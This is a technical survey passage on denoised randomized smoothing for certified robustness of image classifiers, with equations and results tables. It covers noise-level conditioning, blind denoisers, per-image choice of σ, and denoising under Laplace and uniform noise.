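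Most diffusion models take σ, or the matching timestep, as a second input. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, a noise embedding, which turns that number into a list of values, typically sines and cosines at different frequencies. The network processes these values along with the image. NCSNv2, the design that Lee used, has no such input and uses σ only to divide its output.

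EDM, the 2022 diffusion model from Karras and colleagues, also rescales what goes into the network and what comes out. If F is the network, the denoiser is

D(y; σ) = c_skip y + c_out F(c_in y; σ).

The three factors depend on σ and on σ_d, the standard deviation of the clean pixel values:

c_in = 1/√(σ_d² + σ²), c_skip = σ_d²/(σ_d² + σ²), c_out = σσ_d/√(σ_d² + σ²).

A noisy pixel value has variance σ_d² + σ², so scaling by c_in gives the input a standard deviation of 1 at every noise level. The term c_skip y would be the posterior mean if the clean values were Gaussian with mean zero, and it shrinks y towards zero as in Saremi and Srivastava's Gaussian example. The network F only supplies the correction to this rough estimate. Because c_out is the standard deviation of that correction, F's target also has a standard deviation of 1 at every noise level.

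The scaling changes what the network estimates as σ grows. With σ_d = 0.5 and σ = 0.01, c_skip is 0.9996 and c_out is about 0.01, so F mainly estimates the noise, and an error of 0.1 in its output changes the denoised image by only 0.001. At σ = 10, c_skip is 0.0025 and c_out is about 0.5, so F mainly estimates the clean image, and the same error changes the result by 0.05. If the network always estimated the noise, the error would be multiplied by σ, so at σ = 10 it would change the result by 1.0, twice the standard deviation of the clean values.

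### Training on many levels improves each one

Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise to find out why diffusion models beat earlier denoisers even when run only once. Three were each trained on a single noise level, as in the original denoised smoothing. The table gives the plain accuracy, not certified accuracy, of an unmodified ViT classifier on images denoised in one step.

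| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 84.5 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| full range of a diffusion model | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

The single-level models are almost useless away from the noise level they were trained on. The model trained at σ = 0.25 reaches only 16.2% at σ = 0.5, where guessing would give 10%. More surprisingly, the model trained at σ = 0.5 also fails at σ = 0.25, even though the noise is weaker. Cohen and colleagues' classifiers had performed better with less noise than they were trained on. Part of the failure may come from the second input, since a network trained at one level has only ever received one value there.

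Adding the other two levels to training raised accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 60.1% to 68.1%, although that test uses neither of them. Training on the full range raised it to 72.3%. At σ = 1.0, the full-range model did slightly worse than the model trained from 0 to 1.0 (44.8% against 46.0%). The difference is too small to show whether very strong noise takes up some of the network's capacity. In another experiment by Carlini and colleagues, one-step denoising followed by a ViT reached 50.8% at σ = 1.0.

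Lee had made a similar comparison a year earlier with NCSNv2, training separate networks at σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. The network trained on many noise levels gave higher certified accuracy than the separate networks, though Lee published the results only as curves. The effect is more believable because the two experiments used different network designs and different metrics.

Its cause is less clear. Lee gives the same reasons that Song and Ermon gave for image generation, chiefly that large noise fills regions that would otherwise contain few examples. Those reasons fit generation better than denoising. A denoiser trained only at σ = 0.5 has already seen inputs from the test distribution, so it has no empty regions to fill. A more likely explanation, which neither paper tests, is that the tasks overlap. The network learns fine detail from lightly noisy images and overall layout from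 very noisy ones, and it needs both to denoise at σ = 0.5.

### Denoisers that are not told σ

If NCSNv2 can manage without σ as an input, perhaps other networks can too. A blind denoiser trains on noisy images of many levels and never learns which level produced which image. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, derive the best possible one:

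f*(y) = ∫ D(y; σ) Π(σ | y) dσ.

Here D(y; σ) is the best denoiser for a known σ, and Π(σ | y) is the posterior probability of each noise level given the noisy image. This posterior is proportional to how often the level occurs in training multiplied by p_σ(y), the density of y at that level. The formula holds because regression with squared error learns the average target for each input. The noisy image y could have been produced at many noise levels. The average clean image for one level is D(y; σ), and the overall average weights each level by Π(σ | y).

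A single pixel value gives little information about σ. In the earlier example with clean values −1 and +1, suppose that σ is either 0.5 or 1 with equal chance. For y = 0.3, the posterior mean is 0.834 if σ = 0.5 and 0.291 if σ = 1. The density of y is 0.163 for σ = 0.5 and 0.242 for σ = 1, so the posterior probabilities of the two levels are about 0.40 and 0.60. The best blind estimate is 0.51, which is far from the posterior mean at either level.

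An image's thousands of pixel values together give a much better estimate of the noise level σ than any one of them does. For an image with d pixel values, the length of the noise vector is close to σ√d, with a relative spread of about 1/√(2d). A defender who knew the clean image could subtract it and estimate σ from the length of the remaining noise, to within about 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on a cropped ImageNet picture.

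Intrinsic dimension matters because the clean image is unknown. If clean images vary in only k of the d directions, everything in the other d − k directions of the noisy image is noise, and its length there is about σ√(d − k). When k is far below d, this length gives σ nearly as accurately as knowing the clean image would. *The Geometry of Noise* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar, 2026) describes the result as a set of thin shells around the data, one for each noise level, that hardly overlap. On CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.25 has a length of 13.9 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and noise of σ = 0.26 has a length of 14.4, which is three standard deviations away. If k equals d, every direction contains image content, and a strong signal can be mistaken for strong noise.

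Kadkhodaie and colleagues demonstrate both cases with a mixture of two Gaussians that varies in k = 2 directions. They know the mixture's score exactly, so training error can't affect the results. Their blind denoiser estimates σ from the noisy point by maximum likelihood, then applies Tweedie's formula. They repeat this step to generate new points. The generated points follow the mixture when d = 500, where the estimates of σ cluster tightly around the true level, but not when d = 2, where the estimates scatter widely.

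### The limit on reading σ from one image

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also prove a bound for data of low intrinsic dimension. Relative to its true value, the precision 1/σ² has a mean squared error of order

1/d + k²/d².

They measure k by how many small balls it takes to cover the set of clean images. For a flat set, k is roughly the number of directions times a logarithm. With k set to the number of directions and constants ignored, the expression is 0.002 for k = 2 and d = 500, and 1.5 for k = d = 2.

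*A Statistical Theory for Blind Denoising* (Shen, September 2026) proved that the expression is the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no method can guarantee a substantially smaller worst-case error. The first term is unavoidable for any distribution of clean images, because a finite number of pixel values determines the noise level only to limited precision. The second term arises because variety among the clean images can look like a change in the noise.

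Shen's construction for the second term is simple. Let the clean data be an equal mixture of M Gaussian clouds with variances 0, δ, 2δ and so on up to (M − 1)δ, where δ is about k/d. Noise adds its own variance to each cloud. If the noise variance rises by δ, every cloud takes on the variance that the next one had before, and the new mixture matches the old one except at its two ends. An observer who sees one noisy point can hardly tell the two situations apart. (The clouds are then replaced by finite sets of points, so that the data really have low intrinsic dimension.)

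The second term is smaller than the first when k is below √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a cropped ImageNet image. When k is larger, the variety of the images is the main obstacle.

Shen also shows that the length of a noisy image can be a poor guide to σ. The obvious estimate of σ² subtracts the average squared length of clean images from the squared length of the noisy one and divides by d. But clean images can vary in length even if their intrinsic dimension is low, as bright and dark photographs do, and the estimate is then too high for bright images. Maximum likelihood avoids this error by using the whole distribution. The simple estimate works for strongly log-concave data, which have a single peak and may vary in all d directions, so low intrinsic dimension is sufficient for estimating σ but not necessary. Shen's theory assumes that the distribution of clean images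 is known exactly, whereas a trained network only approximates it.

### Blind denoisers on real images

Even so, trained networks seem to estimate the noise level well from the image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two versions of a 13-million-parameter network on photographs of faces and of bedrooms, identical except that one received σ. On test images, the two denoised about equally well across the range of noise levels. Giving the network that received σ too low a value left noise in the image, and giving it too high a value blurred the image.

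Image generation is a harder test because small errors can build up over many steps. Sun and colleagues removed the noise input from a range of CIFAR-10 generators and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). EDM's FID rose from 1.99 to 3.36. A version of EDM that they redesigned for blind use, with c_out fixed at 1, rose from 2.04 to 2.23. A flow-matching model improved from 3.01 to 2.61. The only severe loss was with DDIM, a deterministic sampler, whose FID rose from 3.99 to 40.90.

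The DDIM network estimates noise. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues argue that networks that do this greatly amplify errors in the inferred noise level, while networks that output a velocity keep those errors bounded. The DDIM network did much better with a random sampler (5.41 after 1,000 steps). Sun and colleagues suspect that adding fresh noise at each step lets errors cancel.

They also tried giving the generator an estimate of σ from a small separate network. This worked about as well as giving it no estimate, whether or not the small network had trained on the true levels. That fits the theory, since both versions have to infer σ from the same noisy image.

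Randomized smoothing needs blind denoisers less than image generation does. In generation, the noise left in a half-finished image depends on all the earlier steps and can drift from the planned schedule. Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured this drift and found that a standard sampler gave its network a higher noise level than the image actually contained. A blind network responds to the actual noise, and they judged that the faces it generated looked better. In smoothing, the defender adds the noise and so knows σ exactly, and a one-step denoiser has no schedule to drift from. For smoothing, the research on blind denoisers mostly helps explain why a network like Lee's could work at every noise level without being given σ.

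### Why σ cannot simply follow the image

A shared network also lets the defender change σ without any training. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies widely among CIFAR-10 test images. The usual results tables don't show this variation, because they give the best σ separately for each radius. Jeong and Shin (2023) point out in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that the resulting curve doesn't belong to any actual classifier, since a defender facing a new image doesn't know which σ to use.

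If a defender certifies an image at several noise levels and keeps the answer with the largest radius, that radius can be false. Suppose an image gets the label "cat" with radius 0.60 at σ = 0.5 and the label "dog" with radius 0.35 at σ = 1.0. The defender answers "cat" and promises that the answer holds up to a distance of 0.60. If an attacker moves the image by 0.20, the first radius can fall to 0.40 and the second can rise to 0.55. The defender would then answer "dog", even though the image moved by less than 0.60.

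Each certificate was correct on its own. But the theorem from Cohen and colleagues applies only when σ is the same for both images, and the attack changed σ. A valid certificate therefore has to cover the choice of σ as well as the label.

Jeong and Shin write that later work found that several early per-image schemes gave invalid certificates. Other schemes store a region around each tested image and fix σ within it, so the answer to one query can depend on earlier ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev also cite a 2022 result by Peter Súkeník and colleagues, who showed that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary only a little from image to image.

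### A cascade of noise levels

Jeong and Shin's cascade starts at the highest noise level, σ = 1.0, and returns any label that gets more than half the votes. Otherwise it tries σ = 0.5, then 0.25, and abstains if no level gives a majority. In the example above, it would return "dog" with a valid radius of 0.35.

If the cascade stops at level σ_k with the label A, its certified radius is the smaller of two quantities:

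σ_k Φ⁻¹(p) and the minimum of σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − q).

Here p is a lower bound on A's vote share at σ_k, and q is an upper bound on another label's share at a higher level σ_j. The minimum is taken over all such labels and levels. The first quantity guarantees that A keeps its majority at σ_k, where the cascade stopped. The second guarantees that no other label gains a majority earlier in the cascade. A itself may gain one there, since the answer would still be A.

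An undecided vote at a high noise level can limit the radius even when the vote at a lower level is confident. For example, suppose the cascade finds no majority at σ = 1.0, where the strongest wrong label has at most 40% of the votes, and stops at σ = 0.5 with p = 0.9. The vote at σ = 0.5 gives 0.64, but the vote at σ = 1.0 gives only 0.25, so the radius is 0.25.

The table gives Jeong and Shin's certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, using a ViT classifier and the same diffusion model as Carlini and colleagues.

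| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| cascade of all three | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| cascade with fine-tuned denoiser | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

The cascade more than doubles the plain accuracy of σ = 1.0 alone and still certifies large radii. (Its lead at radius 2.0 can't be real, because only images that stop at σ = 1.0 can have a radius that large.) But a defender who cares about only one radius does better with a single level: σ = 0.25 for a radius of 0.5, or σ = 0.5 for a radius of 1.0 or 1.5.

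The main danger for a cascade is a confident mistake at a high noise level, because the lower levels then cannot correct it. On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin split the errors of a smoothed classifier at σ = 1.0 into confident errors, where the wrong label had a majority, and errors without such a majority. Cascading cut the second kind from 43.8% of images to 5.0% but raised confident errors from 7.6% to 14.5%. The fine-tuning in the last row of the table targets confident errors. When two noisy copies of an image get the same wrong label, it trains the denoiser to make their labels differ. This requires gradients from the classifier, so the denoiser is no longer independent of it.

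Combining noise levels in a cascade appears to work better when they share a denoiser. On CIFAR-10, a cascade with one diffusion model and one classifier classified 80.5% of images correctly at radius 0, compared with 70.7% for a cascade of three classifiers, each trained on its own noise level. The two approaches were closer at σ = 0.25 alone, where the shared denoiser reached 89.5% and the separately trained classifier 87.0%. Jeong and Shin attribute the cascade's larger gap to more frequent disagreement among separately trained classifiers.

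### Certifying the choice of σ

Dual randomized smoothing, published in December 2025, uses a second smoothed classifier, whose classes are noise levels, to choose σ for each image. This estimator predicts a σ from each noisy copy of the image after denoising, and the most common prediction is used. Its own noise level is fixed, so the theorem from Cohen and colleagues gives a radius R_σ within which its choice cannot change. The defender then smooths the image classifier with the chosen σ and gets a second radius, R_c. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Within it, every attacked image receives the same σ as the original, so the theorem also applies to the image classifier.

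Each certificate can fail through bad luck in sampling, so Sun, Mao and Vechev allow each one a 0.05% risk, half the usual 0.1%. With 10,000 copies, this lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from about 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

Training the estimator requires a rough certified radius for each training image at every candidate σ, computed from 100 noisy copies. The training labels reflect the size of the radius at each σ, so the estimator is penalized little for choosing the second-best σ when it is nearly as good as the best. The estimator must also be robust, because an uncertain choice of σ gives a small R_σ, which limits the final radius however confident the image classifier is.

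Their ImageNet experiments allow σ = 0.5 or 1.0 and use the same diffusion model and BEiT classifier as Carlini and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. "Tuned" means the cascade uses Jeong and Shin's fine-tuned denoiser and the dual method uses a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images.

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
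| fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| dual | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| cascade, tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| dual, tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The tuned dual method beats the cascade by 3 to 7 percentage points at the middle radii but trails it by 8 points at radius 2.0. (The paper's headline gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% are relative.) Even after tuning, the dual method is slightly behind an untuned classifier with a fixed σ = 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5. At radius 2.0, however, it reaches 17.0%, while that classifier can certify nothing.

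Choosing σ also takes time. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 14.1 seconds with a fixed σ and 22.6 seconds with the dual method. The cascade averaged 20.2 seconds, but an image that goes through all three levels takes 42 seconds.

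## Whether a Gaussian score can remove Laplace and uniform noise, 2011 to 2026

A score network trained on Gaussian noise can remove that noise at many values of σ. Lee claimed that the same network also works for other noise types. Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 distances, but uniform noise is better for certifying ℓ1 distances. If Lee is right, a defender who wants ℓ1 certificates can use an existing diffusion model; otherwise, each noise type needs its own denoiser.

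### Certificates for ℓ1 distances

Laplace noise gives each pixel value a change u with density proportional to e^(−|u|/b), which has a standard deviation of √2 b. An attack of ℓ1 length ‖δ‖₁ multiplies the density of any noisy copy by at most e^(‖δ‖₁/b). The share of copies that do not get label A, which starts at 1 − pA, can grow by no more than that factor. A keeps its majority as long as this share stays below one half, so the certified radius is

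R = −b log(2(1 − pA)).

Jiaye Teng, Guang-He Lee and Yang Yuan derived this formula, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recovered it by a different method in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

Uniform noise changes each pixel value by an amount between −λ and λ and has a standard deviation of λ/√3. The noisy copies fill a box around the image, and every point in the box is equally likely. An attack shifts the box. In the worst case, label A held all of the part that the shifted box no longer covers, and that part is at most a share ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the whole. The radius is therefore

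R = 2λ(pA − ½).

Guang-He Lee and colleagues published this formula as a warm-up example in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They called the radius "inadequate" because it can never exceed λ.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* covers both results with one formula. If the noise is independent across pixel values and has a symmetric density whose logarithm is concave, the ℓ1 radius is F⁻¹(pA), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise on a single pixel value. The formula uses only one pixel value because the worst ℓ1 attack puts its whole perturbation on one. For Gaussian noise, the formula gives σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals the ℓ2 radius.

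The table compares the ℓ1 radii when all three types of noise have a standard deviation of 0.5, so b = 0.354 and λ = 0.866.

| Noise type | pA = 0.7 | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.26 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Laplace | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.38 |
| uniform | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close and the smallest when it is nearly unanimous, but in practice it still gives the highest certified accuracy. The next table shows the certified accuracy, in per cent, that Yang and colleagues report at five ℓ1 radii for classifiers trained on the matching noise.

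| Dataset | Noise type | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet | uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |

The ceiling of λ mattered little because classifiers tolerate a lot of uniform noise. When Levine and Feizi reran the uniform method on CIFAR-10, the best noise level for a radius of 4 was σ = 3.5. That noise spans about twelve times the brightness range, but the smoothed classifier labelled 53% of the images correctly.

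Those classifiers were trained on noisy images. In 2026 tests by Lin and colleagues, uniform smoothing certified 53.6% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 with such training, but only 5.7% without it. An off-the-shelf classifier therefore needs a denoiser for uniform noise too.

### What the score reveals under other noise

Let q be the density of the noise and p_q the density of the noisy images. The derivation of Tweedie's formula began by differentiating the noisy density and dividing by it. The same two steps for a general q give

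∇ log p_q(y) = E[∇ log q(y − x) | y],

where the gradients are with respect to y. In words, the noisy score is the posterior average of the gradient of log q(y − x). Leban (2025), in *Energy-Tweedie*, describes this identity as a "generalized Tweedie" formula.

For Gaussian noise, the gradient of the log density is (x − y)/σ². This is linear in x, so the score, which is its average given y, contains the posterior mean E[x | y], and we can rearrange to solve for it. No other noise has a log density with a linear gradient, so under any other noise the score averages a different function of x, and rearranging it does not give the posterior mean.

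For Laplace noise, the gradient for each pixel value is +1/b if the clean value is above the noisy one and −1/b if it is below. The score is then

(P(clean value above y) − P(clean value below y)) / b.

It tells us which side of y the clean value is probably on, but not how far away it is.

For uniform noise, log q is constant inside the box, so its gradient there is zero. The identity itself fails because q drops abruptly to zero at the edges. For a single pixel value, differentiating the noisy density directly gives

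p_q′(y) = (p(y + λ) − p(y − λ)) / (2λ).

The slope at y depends only on how common clean values are at exactly distance λ from y.

The table below extends the earlier example, which had two equally likely clean values, −1 and +1, and a noisy value of 0.3, to all three noise types at the same σ of 0.5. The last column shows the result of putting the correct score for each noise type into the Gaussian formula, y + σ² × score.

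| Noise type | Posterior mean | Score at 0.3 | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.83 | 2.13 | 0.83 |
| Laplace | 0.69 | 1.95 | 0.79 |
| uniform | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

Under Laplace noise, +1 is about 5.5 times as likely as −1, compared with 11 times under Gaussian noise, so the posterior mean is lower. Under uniform noise, −1 is impossible because it would need noise of 1.3 and the limit is 0.866, so the clean value must be +1. But the noisy density is flat around y = 0.3, so the score is zero and the Gaussian formula returns 0.3 instead of +1.

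Doubling the uniform noise to σ = 1 lets both clean values produce 0.3 with equal probability, so the posterior mean drops from 1 to 0. The score at 0.3 is still zero, so a formula that uses only y, σ² and the score at y cannot get this change from the score.

A defender with a Gaussian-trained network would not have the Laplace or uniform score. The network would return its Gaussian answer, 0.83, whatever the noise was. That is wrong by 0.14 for Laplace noise and by 0.17 for uniform noise. The certificate remains valid because any denoiser is allowed, but these errors reduce accuracy.

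If 100 pixels in a patch of sky share the same unknown brightness and have Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, the best estimate of that brightness is essentially their average, which has a typical error of 0.05. The average has the same error for Laplace and uniform noise with the same σ, but the median has an error of only about 0.04 for Laplace noise, and the midpoint between the largest and smallest values has an error of about 0.012 for uniform noise. A network that has learned to average can't use the sharp limits of uniform noise to get this more accurate estimate.

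Laplace noise also produces more outliers than Gaussian noise. Of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, an average of about 11 would receive Laplace noise of more than four standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for Gaussian noise. Because such outliers are rare in Gaussian training, a denoiser trained that way might keep them as part of the image.

### Why Gaussian scores are enough in principle

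A Gaussian score network may still have the information needed to remove Laplace and uniform noise. An exact score at one noise level fixes the noisy density up to a constant factor, and the constant follows because total probability must be 1. Gaussian noise multiplies each frequency component ω of the clean density by e^(−σ²ω²/2). This factor is never zero, so dividing by it recovers the clean density, which is enough to compute the posterior mean for any noise.

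At σ = 0.5, a component with ω = 10 shrinks by a factor of about 270,000, and the division that restores it magnifies any error in the estimated score by the same factor. Scores at small σ need far less correction, but a trained network's scores at small σ are reliable only close to real images.

A more practical route is to draw clean images from the posterior distribution. As in Lee's multi-step denoiser, the gradient of the log posterior density is

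∇ log p(x) + ∇ log q(y − x),

this time with respect to x. A Gaussian-trained network at a small noise level approximates the first term. The second is known exactly because the defender chose the noise. A sampler that takes many small steps along this sum, adding a little fresh noise each time, would draw plausible clean images for Laplace noise without any new training. In the two-value example, an accurate sampler would return +1 in about 85% of draws, and the draws would average 0.69. Uniform noise works too if the sampler never leaves the box around y.

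This sampler needs many network evaluations for one draw and many draws for one posterior mean. The defender has to denoise 10,000 or more copies per image. Starting at a large noise level and lowering it makes the search easier, but it also makes the sum only approximate, because at an intermediate level x is a noisy image and q(y − x) is no longer the right probability for y. The error disappears only as that level approaches zero.

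### Lee's experiments with Laplace and uniform noise

For Laplace and uniform noise, Lee uses the multi-step denoiser and changes only the noise term. The denoiser follows the same sum of two gradients without adding fresh noise.

For Gaussian noise, the noise term is (y − x)/σ², a pull towards y that grows with distance. For Laplace noise it is

sign(y − x)/b,

taken separately for each pixel value. The pull has the same strength at any distance. A pixel value therefore stays at its noisy value unless the score pushes on it with a force greater than 1/b. If the score does push harder, the pixel value can move a long way, which suits noise with occasional outliers.

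The noise term's constant pull toward y can overshoot when steps are large. Lee uses a slightly larger step-size constant for Laplace noise, 0.00003, which makes each step 0.3σᵢ² instead of 0.2σᵢ² on the earlier reading of Lee's step-size rule. At a smoothing level of 0.5, the noise term then moves a pixel value by about 0.63 at the second of the 32 levels. If the score had moved that value 0.1 away from y, the noise term would move it past y by about half the brightness range. By σᵢ = 0.1, the noise term moves the value by less than 0.01 per step, so later steps can correct the overshoot. A standard remedy is to stop the pull when the value reaches y, but Lee's algorithm does not do this.

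For uniform noise the noise term is zero inside the box, and the update reduces to

x ← x + 0.2 [D(x; σᵢ) − x],

where D is the Gaussian one-step denoiser. The type of noise has disappeared from the formula. The result is close to the deterministic sampler for Gaussian diffusion models, which at this spacing of levels would move the image 14% of the way to D at each step instead of 20%. To use the fact that the noise is uniform, the algorithm must keep every pixel value within λ of y, for example by clipping it after each step. In the two-value example that restriction alone rules out −1. Lee does not mention clipping or any other way of enforcing the box.

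Lee plots certified accuracy for Laplace and uniform noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, up to an ℓ1 radius of about 1.5, next to curves for classifiers trained on the same noise. Lee describes denoised smoothing as comparable to classifiers trained on noise, but gives no numbers for the ℓ1 experiments.

The plots show that a defender can get certificates by running a Gaussian-trained network on other noise, but not how much the noise term contributed. To measure that, Lee would have had to compare the Laplace version with the Gaussian update on the same noisy images, or with a denoiser trained on Laplace noise. The ℓ1 plots also have no one-step curve, so applying the wrong formula once might have done about as well with 1/32 of the computation.

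Lee's score network is also limited because it learned noise levels only up to 1.0. At that level λ is 1.73, and the radius of a uniform certificate cannot exceed λ. On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing beats Laplace smoothing by the most at a radius of about 2, where Levine and Feizi's best noise level was σ = 1.75. A score network for that level would have to train on stronger noise, as diffusion models for image generation already do.

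Lee writes that the method applies to any noise with a log-concave density. That includes Laplace and uniform noise, but the paper's recovery theorem covers only Gaussian noise.

### Formulas for other kinds of noise

Statisticians had already studied how to estimate the posterior mean under non-Gaussian noise. Raphan and Simoncelli (2011), in *Least Squares Estimation Without Priors or Supervision*, gave a general expression for the best squared-error estimator when the noise process is known but the prior is not. Their method learns from noisy measurements alone. In their tests, with moderate to large amounts of data, it performed about as well as regression on pairs of clean and noisy values. *UNSURE* (2024) classes it as an empirical Bayes method, a family that covers a large class of noise distributions.

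The Laplace case shows why such an estimator cannot simply reuse a Gaussian score. For one pixel value, the posterior mean is

E[x | y] = y + σ² r′(y) / p_q(y),

where r is the density of noisy values after a second dose of the same Laplace noise. This follows from the fact that the density of two doses together, call it q₂, satisfies σ² q₂′(u) = −u q(u). Averaging over the clean values turns the right side into minus the expected noise. At y = 0.3 in the example, r′ is 0.180 and p_q is 0.116, which gives 0.69 as it should.

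Tweedie's formula has p_q′ in place of r′. r′(y) depends on noisy densities all around y, while the score describes only the immediate neighbourhood. Both r and p_q are also specific to Laplace noise, so a defender would have to estimate them from Laplace-noised images. Someone who has clean images can more easily add Laplace noise to them and train a denoiser on squared error. That denoiser learns the posterior mean for whatever noise it is trained on, without a formula, but it requires training a new network.

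Leban connects the general identity to scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a probabilistic forecast against the outcome. One such rule, the energy score, is the average distance between the forecast's samples and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. Leban treats the posterior distribution of clean images as the forecast and the noisy image y as the outcome, and proves that the noisy score is proportional to the gradient of the grade with respect to y, with the forecast held fixed and the rule's distance matched to the noise. The term for pairs of samples does not contain y, so its gradient is zero, which leaves the general identity.

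The result explains why a correct mean is enough for Gaussian noise. The matching rule for that noise is squared distance, which any forecast with the correct mean minimises. For Laplace-like noise, a forecast minimises the rule only if it matches the entire posterior.

Leban's main method computes the score from posterior samples. This is less useful for denoised smoothing, because a defender who could sample the posterior under Laplace noise could denoise by averaging the samples, without needing the score. Leban also describes a version of denoising score matching for non-Gaussian noise, which regresses on the gradient of the log noise density. The network takes the noise parameters as input, so one network could cover a range of noise shapes, but only if it is trained on them.

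Leban demonstrates score estimation on two-dimensional points, not images. The paper mainly treats noise whose density depends on the noise's (possibly stretched) Euclidean length. In more than one dimension, the Laplace noise in this family differs from the Laplace noise used for ℓ1 certificates, which is independent for each pixel value. The paper's general identity covers independent Laplace noise but not uniform noise, because the theory requires a density that is positive everywhere.

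Tang, Touzi and colleagues (2026), in *Tweedie's Formulae and Diffusion Generative Models Beyond Gaussian*, study noise whose strength depends on the current value. In geometric Brownian motion, for instance, random changes multiply a value instead of being added to it. Taking logarithms turns this into ordinary Gaussian noise, so the formula for the score contains the posterior mean of log x, not of x. Tang and colleagues derive a separate training objective for each process and use the resulting models to generate images and financial time series. None of these processes adds Laplace or uniform noise to an image, and a network trained on Gaussian noise can't replace their models.

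### Denoisers trained on uniform noise

If Gaussian scores don't suit uniform noise, a defender can train on uniform noise directly, though an experiment by Levine and Feizi suggests that this is harder than it sounds. They compared uniform noise with their splitting noise, which replaces each pixel value with the middle of a randomly cut piece of the brightness range.

When uniform noise between −λ and λ is added to a pixel whose clean value is between 0 and 1, the noisy value often carries no information about the clean one. With λ = 1.5, the noisy value can lie anywhere from −1.5 to 2.5. Two-thirds of the time it falls between −0.5 and 1.5, where every clean value was equally likely to produce it. Outside that range, it limits what the clean value could have been. A noisy value of 2.2, for example, means that the clean value was at least 0.7.

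Splitting noise presents the same facts more conveniently. It represents every uninformative value as exactly 0.5, and "at least 0.7" as 0.85, the middle of the piece from 0.7 to 1. A fixed function g converts uniform noise into independent splitting noise, one pixel value at a time:

- g(z) = (z + λ)/2 if z is below 1 − λ;
- g(z) = ½ if z is between 1 − λ and λ;
- g(z) = (z − λ + 1)/2 if z is above λ.

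The function discards no information about the clean image. A perfect denoiser would therefore do equally well with either kind of noise, so any remaining difference must come from what the network failed to learn.

At high noise, classifiers trained on splitting noise did considerably better than those trained on uniform noise. Levine and Feizi trained denoisers on CIFAR-10 with either the stability loss or squared error, and neither closed the gap. They also trained a squared-error denoiser and a new classifier together on noisy images, but independent splitting noise still did better at σ = 2.0 and above. Uniform noise appeared better only at large radii with the plain squared-error denoiser at σ = 3.5, but that smoothed classifier was right on only about 10% of clean images, the same accuracy as always returning one label.

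A classifier trained directly on uniform noise of that strength was right 53% of the time, so the noisy images still contained plenty of information that the denoiser did not preserve. Part of the difficulty is that the network has to learn to ignore a wide band of pixel values that look informative but aren't. These make up 42% of values at σ = 0.5, 71% at σ = 1.0 and 92% at σ = 3.5. For example, 0.2 is evidence for a darker pixel than 0.8 is under Gaussian noise, but both values are in the uninformative band under uniform noise of σ = 0.5.

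The denoisers were small by the standards of diffusion models, and Levine and Feizi did not try a Gaussian-trained network. A larger denoiser might well learn g, but it doesn't have to, because g is known in advance and a defender can apply it to each noisy copy before passing it to any network.

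## Denoising errors and the time a certificate takes, 2022 to 2026

Even a good score network leaves errors in the denoised images, and a classifier trained on clean photographs is less accurate on them. Some researchers have responded by using more elaborate denoising on each noisy copy, and others have retrained the classifier. A certificate usually needs at least 10,000 noisy copies of an image, so a method that adds network calls for every copy quickly becomes impractical.

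### Where the mismatch comes from

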